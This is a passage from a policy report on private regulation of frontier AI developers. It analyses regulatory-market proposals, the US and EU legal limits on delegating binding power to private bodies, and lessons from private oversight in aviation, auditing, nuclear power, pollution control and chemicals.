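which comes to 9.6 percent under the lax regulator and 2.5 percent under the strict one. Under Ball's framework, a regulator that loses its license takes every client's safe harbor with it. Each company's expected yearly loss is therefore the chance of a disaster among the five, times the chance that the state then revokes the license, times $500 million.

| Chance that the state revokes the license after a disaster | Expected yearly loss per company, lax regulator | Expected yearly loss per company, strict regulator | Extra cost of the lax regulator |
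|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $38.4 million | $9.9 million | $28.5 million |
| 10% | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

Suppose the lax regulator saves each company $10 million a year through lower fees and lighter audits. If companies expect the state to act 80 percent of the time, the saving is not worth the risk. It becomes worth the risk below about 28 percent, so at 10 percent all five companies have a reason to choose the lax regulator. The table assumes that a strict regulator is as likely as a lax one to lose its license after a disaster. Ball's commission would revoke licenses only for negligence or misconduct, so a strict regulator would usually keep its license. That would widen the gaps to at most $38.4 million at 80 percent and $4.8 million at 10 percent, but the lax regulator would still be cheaper at 10 percent.

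The example also shows why Ball would punish all of a regulator's clients together. If only the company that caused the disaster lost its safe harbor, the lax regulator would cost each company just $6 million more a year, even with an 80 percent chance of punishment, which is less than the $10 million saving. But punishing all the clients makes the threat harder to carry out. The commission would have to expose five leading developers to lawsuits at once, though four of them had caused no disaster, and all five would probably lobby against it.

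Hadfield gives several reasons why supervising private regulators should still be easier than supervising developers. Officials can judge a regulator's results without knowing the best way to achieve them. They can demand whatever data they need as a condition of the regulator's license. And private regulators have an incentive to keep their competitors from misleading the government.

This is persuasive for frequent harms, such as car accidents, but for rare disasters the results arrive too late. In the example above, the lax regulator's five clients would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 88 percent for the strict regulator's clients. Officials could therefore learn little from a clean record about which kind of regulator they were dealing with. They would have to judge its testing methods directly, which would require experts.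 The second premise therefore still holds, most strongly for catastrophic risks.

### Compelling and stopping

Under its contracts with developers, a private regulator can refuse to certify one that withholds test results and cancel the certificate of one that ignores its advice. But it has no power over a developer that never joined or decides to leave. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios for governing AI models once they are in use, and notes that voluntary rules bind only the companies that sign up to them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly finds that developers with voluntary safety commitments can correct their own mistakes, but that the commitments give no outside institution the power to make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model.

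Leicht's objection that private regulators have no legal basis for intervening is therefore right about voluntary schemes. It is less decisive against a compulsory regulatory market, where the state would enforce any order the private body gave.

Hadfield's proposal for registering frontier models suggests that the state could gain the power to stop a release without first building a large agency. Cars and medical devices are easier to oversee because officials can buy one and test it. Frontier developers keep much of what matters about their models secret, so governments mostly know what the companies choose to reveal. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry to make the models visible to the state. It would work as follows:

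1. Before offering one of its most advanced models in the country, a developer registers it with the government.
2. The developer discloses how large the model is, how much computing power and what data went into training it, what tests it has run, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The government keeps this information confidential and can punish incomplete or fraudulent answers.
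3. Businesses must check that a model is registered before they buy access to it, just as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country.
4. If a serious danger comes to light, the government suspends the registration, and businesses have to stop using the model.

A developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register. The registry would mainly let government learn which AI systems exist, and Hadfield hopes the registry's staff would form the core of any later agency.

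This off-switch would let the state stop a release with fewer resources than a full licensing system requires. But it works through buyers, so it would not prevent a developer from using a dangerous model inside its own company. Someone also has to decide when to use it. Hadfield suggests one easy case, in which a developer reports a dangerous ability that its competitors have not yet tested for. Harder cases would require officials who can tell a real danger from a false alarm, perhaps within days.

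Classified intelligence raises a similar problem. If a government learns from its spies that a foreign group is trying to turn a particular model into a weapon, a private regulator cannot act on the warning until officials share it. Officials could give the regulator's staff security clearances, but Leicht expects that expensive security requirements would keep new regulators out of the market and in effect let the government choose which ones could exist. Developers could also claim that their most sensitive models are too secret to show to any private body, a claim harder to make to the government.

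The third premise holds with one change. Private bodies can exercise public powers of compulsion, but only if the state delegates those powers to them and backs them up.

### Answering to voters

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman defend the fourth premise in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, even though Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations. They argue that deciding how much risk to accept in return for innovation is a choice about values, and that a private body making this choice speaks only for its members. Börzel adds that governments have a general duty, which companies lack, to justify themselves in terms of the public interest. Governments do not always serve that interest, but they can face political or legal sanctions when they fail.

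Public officials are not always very accountable either. Hadfield notes that campaign donations and the prospect of industry jobs can lead them to favor companies over the public. A private regulator, by contrast, would lose all its business if the government caught it taking bribes or missing its targets. That comparison assumes the government is watching closely, so it relies on the second premise. Private regulation also leaves a long chain between voters and developers. Voters choose legislators, who set up a licensing body, which supervises private regulators, who supervise the developers. Voters might struggle to know whom to blame for a failure.

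The fourth premise therefore holds for choosing goals, but it does not show that public employees must run the tests. A legislature that left testing to private bodies would still need advice from someone other than the developers to set sensible goals.

Hadfield and Freedman also concede that several of the best-known private systems needed public backing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. The US government delegated the coordination of internet names to ICANN. The National Fire Protection Association's safety codes have force because state fire marshals adopt them into law. Their one example without an obvious public backer is the American railroads, which used a private convention to agree on time zones and track gauges. Each railroad gained from using the same clock as its neighbors, so it had a commercial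 reason to join, as companies do with web standards. Companies often have no such reason to adopt AI safety standards.

From this record, Hadfield and Freedman conclude that the state has to provide mandatory minimum standards, liability rules, licensing and democratic legitimacy. Their position is close to Leicht's, but their list doesn't include the public agency he considers essential, one that understands frontier models well enough to step in before a release.

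## Can the law give private bodies binding power?

American and European courts let private bodies take part in binding oversight only if a public body keeps control. The courts disagree about how much control is enough, and their answers determine which of the powers proposed for private AI regulators would survive a lawsuit.

In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving a private party governmental authority without supervising it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

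### Advice and decisions

The doctrine took shape in a case about the coal industry. A 1935 law let the largest producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that would bind their competitors. Every owner owed a 15 percent tax on its coal, but the government refunded most of it to owners who accepted the scheme. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court found the rules "in fact, compulsory" and struck them down. It objected that the law let private people control businesses whose interests often conflicted with their own.

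Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940), the Supreme Court upheld this version because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The Court applied the same test in 2025, in FCC v. Consumers' Research. A private nonprofit calculates how much a federal fund needs to subsidize telephone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission uses its figures to set the charges that phone companies pay. The challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court found it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency with no AI experts could therefore pass this test by approving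 whatever a private regulator sent it.

### The horseracing cases

Horseracing has a closer parallel to a private AI regulator, because one private body both writes and enforces the rules. In 2020 Congress gave this role to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a nonprofit that regulates doping and racetrack safety under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and agree to follow its rules.

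At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this arrangement put a private body above a public agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules. The appeals courts that have since considered the amendment agree that it fixed the rulemaking problem.

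They disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can overturn a penalty later, but the penalty usually takes effect in the meantime. In one case, the Authority's investigators searched a woman's barn, and she received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban. She appealed but then settled. Duncan compares the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, who would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

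The Sixth Circuit, in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), had upheld the same powers six months earlier. It relied on the FTC's right to review every penalty afresh and to suspend it during an appeal. It also thought the FTC could use its power over the rules to require the Authority to get permission before investigating. The Authority had proposed a rule requiring FTC approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. Duncan replies that an agency cannot use a rule to rearrange powers that Congress divided in a statute.

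Part of the disagreement is procedural. The challengers attacked the law as a whole, so the Sixth Circuit asked only whether some uses of it were valid, and left the Authority's power to sue for a later case. Both sides' petitions for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. A legislature need not wait for the Court's answer. It could write an AI law that requires the agency to approve subpoenas, searches and lawsuits in advance, which would meet Duncan's main objection.

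### When later review is too late

Some penalties can cause serious harm before anyone can appeal them. In 2022 FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, ordered Alpine Securities to stop certain practices, and later tried to expel it for disobeying. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled at an early stage of the case that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have forced Alpine to close, so winning a later appeal would have helped it little.

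The D.C. Circuit avoided the larger question of whether FINRA has too much executive power, according to Notice & Comment's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings*. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit treated the ruling as sound and indicated that a horseracing business facing closure could bring a similar challenge. Duncan gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, but pointed out that the SEC has tools the FTC lacks: the SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause.

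### Who appoints the directors?

Congress could avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making an overseer part of the government. The Supreme Court treats the railroad company Amtrak as a government body, for example, because Congress created it for public purposes and the president appoints most of its directors. But anyone who holds a continuing government office with significant power is a federal officer, whom the president must usually appoint with the Senate's consent.

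The Horseracing Authority's own nominating committee chooses its directors. Duncan accepts this because the Authority began as an ordinary Delaware corporation and the government does not control its board. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that directors who receive government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. If the Supreme Court agreed, the president might have to appoint the directors of every private AI regulator with such power. That would undercut Ball's hope of keeping daily oversight away from politics.

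### Overseers who compete with the companies they oversee

American antitrust law separately limits state schemes. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Six of the dental board's eight members were practicing dentists, and the board had sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists who charged less to stop whitening teeth. The Court rejected the board's argument that, as a state agency, it was exempt from antitrust law.

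Active supervision requires more than the approval that satisfied the Court in Consumers' Research. A state official who does not work in the market must actually review the substance of the decision and have the power to veto or change it.

Suppose a state gave binding power to a body like Google's proposed FARO, in which developers would share control, and the body refused to approve a newcomer's model. The newcomer could sue the body under antitrust law, and a state official's signature would not protect the body if the official had not read the decision. The newcomer would still have to prove a violation, and a regulator independent of the industry would be a less likely target for such a suit. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption into a federal law.

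### Discretion in European law

The European Union's equivalent doctrine comes from a dispute in the steel industry. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a system of levies that subsidized imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment. In 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the demand and set limits on delegation, now called the Meroni doctrine. A European institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks whose performance it can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy. The delegate must also meet the duties that would bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

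The Court has since relaxed the doctrine for public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. It stressed that the legislation limited when the agency could act and that courts could review its decisions. The ruling offers more support for giving binding powers to a future European AI agency than to a private regulator.

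Under these limits, a private body could probably check whether a model refused a fixed share of dangerous requests. But deciding how much risk of a biological attack Europeans should accept looks much more like the policy discretion that an institution cannot delegate under Meroni.

Yet private organizations write many of the technical rules for products sold in Europe, through what EU law calls harmonised standards:

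1. Legislation sets general requirements, such as that a toy must be safe.
2. The Commission asks a European standards organization to write a detailed standard.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then prove in some other way that its product complies.

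The EU's AI Act uses the same method. The standards are formally voluntary, which helps to reconcile them with Meroni, but the Court increasingly treats them as law. In a 2016 dispute over crushed rock used in a Dublin building, it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it could interpret them. In 2024 it held that the public interest required the Commission to give access to several standards, mainly on toy safety, that were otherwise on sale.

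For a small company, proving compliance some other way may cost so much that the standard is compulsory in practice. Public control over policy then depends mainly on the Commission's check. That control is harder to keep for AI than for crushed rock, because AI standards can contain the choices that Hadfield and Clark want voters, not engineers, to make.

### Which powers could a private AI regulator have?

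The American cases suggest the following limits for a private regulator created under federal law.

| Power | Control the agency would need |
|---|---|
| Testing models and advising the agency | The freedom to reject the advice |
| Setting standards that every developer must follow | Approval in advance, and the power to change the standards |
| Demanding documents or searching offices | Approval in advance, according to Duncan; the Sixth Circuit accepted the agency's power to regulate searches |
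| Imposing fines | More than later review, according to Duncan; the Sixth Circuit accepted fresh review and the power to suspend a fine |
| Suing a developer | Control over the decision to sue, according to Duncan; the Sixth Circuit left this open |
| Forcing a developer out of business | Review before the order takes effect, under the Alpine ruling |

Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market would need most of these controls, because its private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. Ball does not want his licensing commission to have one of them, broad power over the rules. The original horseracing law was flawed because it lacked this control, so Ball's design depends on being voluntary.

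A developer that declined Ball's offer would face the same lawsuits it faces today, whereas a coal producer that declined faced a new tax. The Court wrote in Carter Coal, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that accepting under such pressure is "to surrender to force". Ball's opt-in scheme is legally much safer, but a legislature could make it more vulnerable by penalizing developers that stay out. If uncertified developers had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, or could no longer sell to the government, a court might well call the scheme compulsory.

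Signing up may not resolve every legal objection either. Horse owners also agree to the Authority's rules when they register, and the Sixth Circuit left open whether this waives their objections and whether the government may demand such a waiver. In Ball's scheme, people harmed by the misuse of a model would lose their right to sue without having agreed to anything. A legislature can limit lawsuits, but here a private body's certificate would determine which victims lost their claims. If the government approved the body's standards, this arrangement would be easier to defend.

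### Uncertain foundations

The doctrine's constitutional basis affects whether it applies to state laws such as California's SB 813. According to *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), the Carter Coal decision rested on due process, the guarantee of fair treatment by government. The Sixth Circuit relies mainly on the federal separation of powers, which does not govern how a state organizes its own government. Due process does bind states, and some state constitutions also limit how private bodies can exercise public power.

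Conflicts of interest also matter for due process. Duncan rejected the horse owners' due process claim partly because the law keeps people with financial interests in racehorses out of the Authority's independent seats. If a private regulator's staff sold their shares in AI developers, as Ball suggests, that could similarly help the regulator in court.

The federal government considers the Fifth Circuit's approach too strict. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often on camera. The Authority proposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. The brief argues that the Authority has therefore, in practice, only made a recommendation. This argument works when the evidence is a short video, but an agency that wanted to reconsider a finding about a model's ability to help with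 biological weapons might have to repeat weeks of testing.

### The staff behind the signature

The horseracing law gives the FTC 60 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve or reject it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five private AI regulators each propose four changes to their standards a year, and that three specialists spend those two months on each proposal. The agency would need

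5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 months of work a year

or ten full-time specialists. That is a small office, but it would consider only the rules. Appeals would need more people, though probably far fewer than in horseracing, where Duncan counted 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

Public review would also slow private regulators down, though a two-month wait is much shorter than the year or more that Ball fears agency rulemaking would take. An agency could save time by approving everything at once. Consumers' Research suggests this would be constitutional even if nobody at the agency understood what they had approved.

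## How has private oversight worked in other industries?

Private bodies have overseen dangerous products and large markets for more than a century. Some helped make everyday life much safer, while others approved products that later caused disasters. Well-known cases can show how an overseer behaved given who paid it and what the government could see and do. A smaller group of studies has measured the effects of these conditions directly. The cases cannot show how often private oversight fails, because governments hold inquiries after disasters but rarely when nothing has gone wrong.

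### Electrical goods and nuclear reactors

Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Government backs the mark in several ways, including workplace safety rules that require many kinds of equipment to have approval from a federally recognized laboratory, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to pursue recalls of dangerous goods. Manufacturers also use laboratories like UL to gain credibility, but Brundage and colleagues find that it has often taken a legal requirement to get all of them to take part.

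UL's clients pay for their own tests, yet the arrangement has lasted. One likely reason is that a lenient laboratory would soon be found out, since bad wiring causes fires that investigators can trace to a particular product. UL also has so many clients that it can afford to lose one.

American nuclear operators fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some on loan from other plants, grade each plant. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not the public. The operators' joint insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

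INPO works alongside a strong public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, stations its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the commission INPO's assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. INPO could therefore threaten a stubborn operator with a penalty it had no power to impose itself.

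Nobody can say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has improved safety, though many people regard it as the best example of an industry policing itself. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries almost every company joins such a program at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate.

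### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into securities chose the agency that would rate them and paid for the rating. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a top rating was valuable even if it was wrong. The SEC had little power to examine the agencies until a 2006 law, which still barred it from regulating their rating methods. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

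Two studies suggest that payment influenced the agencies' ratings, though the agencies could also have made honest mistakes about house prices, as many others did. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes both studies. The first found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The second compared ratings of the same companies by one agency paid by the companies and another paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

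Europe's system for medical devices failed in a different way. Makers of high-risk devices must hire a "notified body", a private certifier that a government has approved, and they can choose which one. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its breast implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It examined the company's quality system but did not test the implants, which PIP was filling with cheap industrial silicone. PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit.

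The French health regulator could inspect the factory itself, but did so effectively only in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. It found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then, surgeons had implanted PIP's products in hundreds of thousands of women. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law did not generally require notified bodies to visit without warning or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Newer EU rules require an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

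TÜV might have been right to approve PIP's procedures as written, but it missed the fraud because the company did not follow them. AI developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates likewise cover management, not the product.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" did this work and were supposed to act for the FAA. Boeing paid them, and its managers chose them, though the FAA had once chosen them itself.

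The FAA had all the formal powers it needed. It could take back any task, demand any document and refuse to approve an aircraft. But according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. In an internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

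In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated by mistake, a result the pilot called catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, later than many foreign regulators did. In 2020, Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protection.

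The aviation case is a reason not to judge oversight by its formal rules. An agency can be formally responsible for every step while the company's employees do most of the work and decide what to tell the agency. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine oversight systems, mostly American, and placed aviation among those with the most public involvement in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. They state that they did not measure whether any of the systems worked.

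### Accountants and stockbrokers

Company auditors are the closest existing model for AI auditors, because they examine confidential information and publish a conclusion that outsiders rely on. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could take auditors to court, but the profession largely reviewed the quality of its own work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its accounts turned out to be false.

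Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit under the SEC that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also limited the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still hire and pay their auditors, although the choice now belongs to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.

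In its 2023 inspections, the board still found that in 46 percent of the audits it examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the problem across all audits because the board concentrates on risky ones, but before 2002 nobody outside the profession collected such figures. The firms also have reason to fear the inspections. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and then improved the files. The lists came from people who had left the board for KPMG or hoped to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Its staff would face the same temptation, since the developers and auditors they supervised would pay well to hire them.

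FINRA gets much of its funding from fees paid by the brokerage firms it oversees, but it also has the strongest public supervisor of any body described here, the SEC. Both still missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the largest known. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Madoff's brokerage firm, but the fraud was in his business managing clients' money, which was largely outside their remit. The SEC did have authority over that business. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, and that its staff never took the basic step of checking with outside parties whether his trades had taken place.

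Madoff's case weakens the arguments on both sides of the debate over AI. It shows that adding a public agency does not guarantee that anyone will check the crucial fact, even if the agency has full legal powers and thousands of employees.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on the effect of auditors' incentives comes from a randomized experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. In individual cases, that effect cannot be separated from everything else that went wrong.

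In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, because the state's pollution control board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, was failing to police them. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the board. The court also added safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

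The system still produced unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board did not trust the reports and barely used them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old rules. For the others, the rules changed in four ways:

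1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
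4. In the second year, fees depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also tested the old system by sending the same engineers to some of the plants that had kept it. At those plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent.

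Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The old system therefore did not fail mainly because lax licensing let in dishonest or incompetent firms.

Emissions from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Honest reports were useful because the board could act on them. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which Duflo and colleagues link to the board reserving its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

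The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each change needed the others. For example, with only a higher fee, plants could still offer auditors bribes, and with only rechecks, auditors would still have a reason to please the plants that might rehire them.

Gujarat's government had helped run the experiment, but it adopted only part of the reform. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, three years after the board's leaders had approved them, because the court also had to agree. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice. The random rechecks at plants required continuing effort from the government, and the board had not introduced them as of 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave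 no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held them back. Two other states studied the reform and changed nothing.

### Promises without penalties

Chemical manufacturers tried a much weaker form of private oversight. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American manufacturers' association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

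The codes required companies to have goals but let them choose their own. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

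King and Lenox tested the program using data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. Companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than other companies. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm.

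Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted even this conclusion because companies choose whether to join. If struggling companies joined to get help, the program could look ineffective even if it was useful. So they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure might force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. That makes joining Responsible Care less expensive, since the company has to do some of the work anyway, but it does not directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the program, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

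Both studies end before or around 2002, when Responsible Care added outside certification, so they show only how the program performed without it. That version closely resembles the early safety policies of frontier developers, who wrote their own commitments and judged their own compliance.

Some companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would find and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional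 deterrence-based enforcement".

The finding about threats complicates the "shadow of hierarchy", the idea that companies regulate themselves to avoid stricter government regulation. A threat may persuade a company to sign a commitment without making the company want to keep it. After the signing, frequent inspections seem to matter more than threats. AI companies' voluntary safety agreement with President Trump may face the same problem.

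### Who pays, who rechecks and who punishes

UL and INPO are both funded by the companies they check, which is evidence against a rule that companies must never pay their overseers. Payment seems to do the most damage when a company can also choose a different overseer and nobody else is likely to notice a lenient verdict. Bankers could choose between rating agencies, and overrated securities looked sound for years. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had no alternative to INPO, and they had good reason to worry about a dangerous plant run by another operator.

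Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews many studies of auditors in finance, government programs and supply chains. It finds that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with a client, could sell it other services, or face more competition. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014) describes the same pressure toward leniency in the food industry, where suppliers pay for their own certification and many want the cheapest available.

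The finding about competition is a problem for regulatory markets. The threat of losing a license might keep private regulators strict, but most of the existing evidence comes from markets without such a firm threat. A legislature could keep several regulators but assign developers to them at random, as Gujarat does, so that developers can't choose. Developers would then lose a freedom that Ball values, the ability to leave a burdensome regulator.

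Rechecks matter because they give an auditor something to lose by being lenient. They also need to be unpredictable, because an announced inspection mainly tests whether a company can prepare for it. PIP knew when TÜV was coming, and KPMG found out which files the oversight board would read.

Finally, somebody has to act on the results. In Gujarat, auditors' reports had little effect until the board had reason to believe them, and even honest reports would have had little effect if the board couldn't close a plant. *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in finance, health and the environment, similarly concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the people who deploy algorithms accountable. In every case with a reasonably good record, a public body could impose a penalty that the company feared. Boeing and Madoff show that such a body can still fail when it relies on the company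 for its information.

### How well do these cases fit frontier AI?

One obvious difference is the number of companies. Gujarat's experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If the engineers recheck each visit with a probability of 20 percent, an auditor who falsifies the readings from ten visits has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰

or 89 percent, of having at least one of them rechecked. Now suppose that an AI auditor examines one developer once a year. With the same 20 percent probability, it has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of going five years without a single recheck. A government could solve this by rechecking every audit, which would be far too expensive for 20,000 factories but not for five or six developers.

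A small number of companies also makes direct public oversight more practical. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in concentrated industries where the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain and the information was sensitive. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could examine company procedures and security under public supervision. This recommendation is based on common practice in other industries, which can be flawed, as the 737 MAX showed.

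One argument for copying INPO is that the AI industry is small, and a disaster at one developer could bring harsh laws down on all of them. But in INPO's early years most American electricity companies served separate territories, so a nuclear plant gave little away by showing its weaknesses to another company's engineers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they would have more to lose by letting rivals inspect their work, and more to gain by cutting corners while the others were careful.

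AI also changes much faster than wiring or reactors. UL and similar bodies developed their standards over many decades, and food testing draws on a century of research. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that an audit state the conditions under which it remains valid and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

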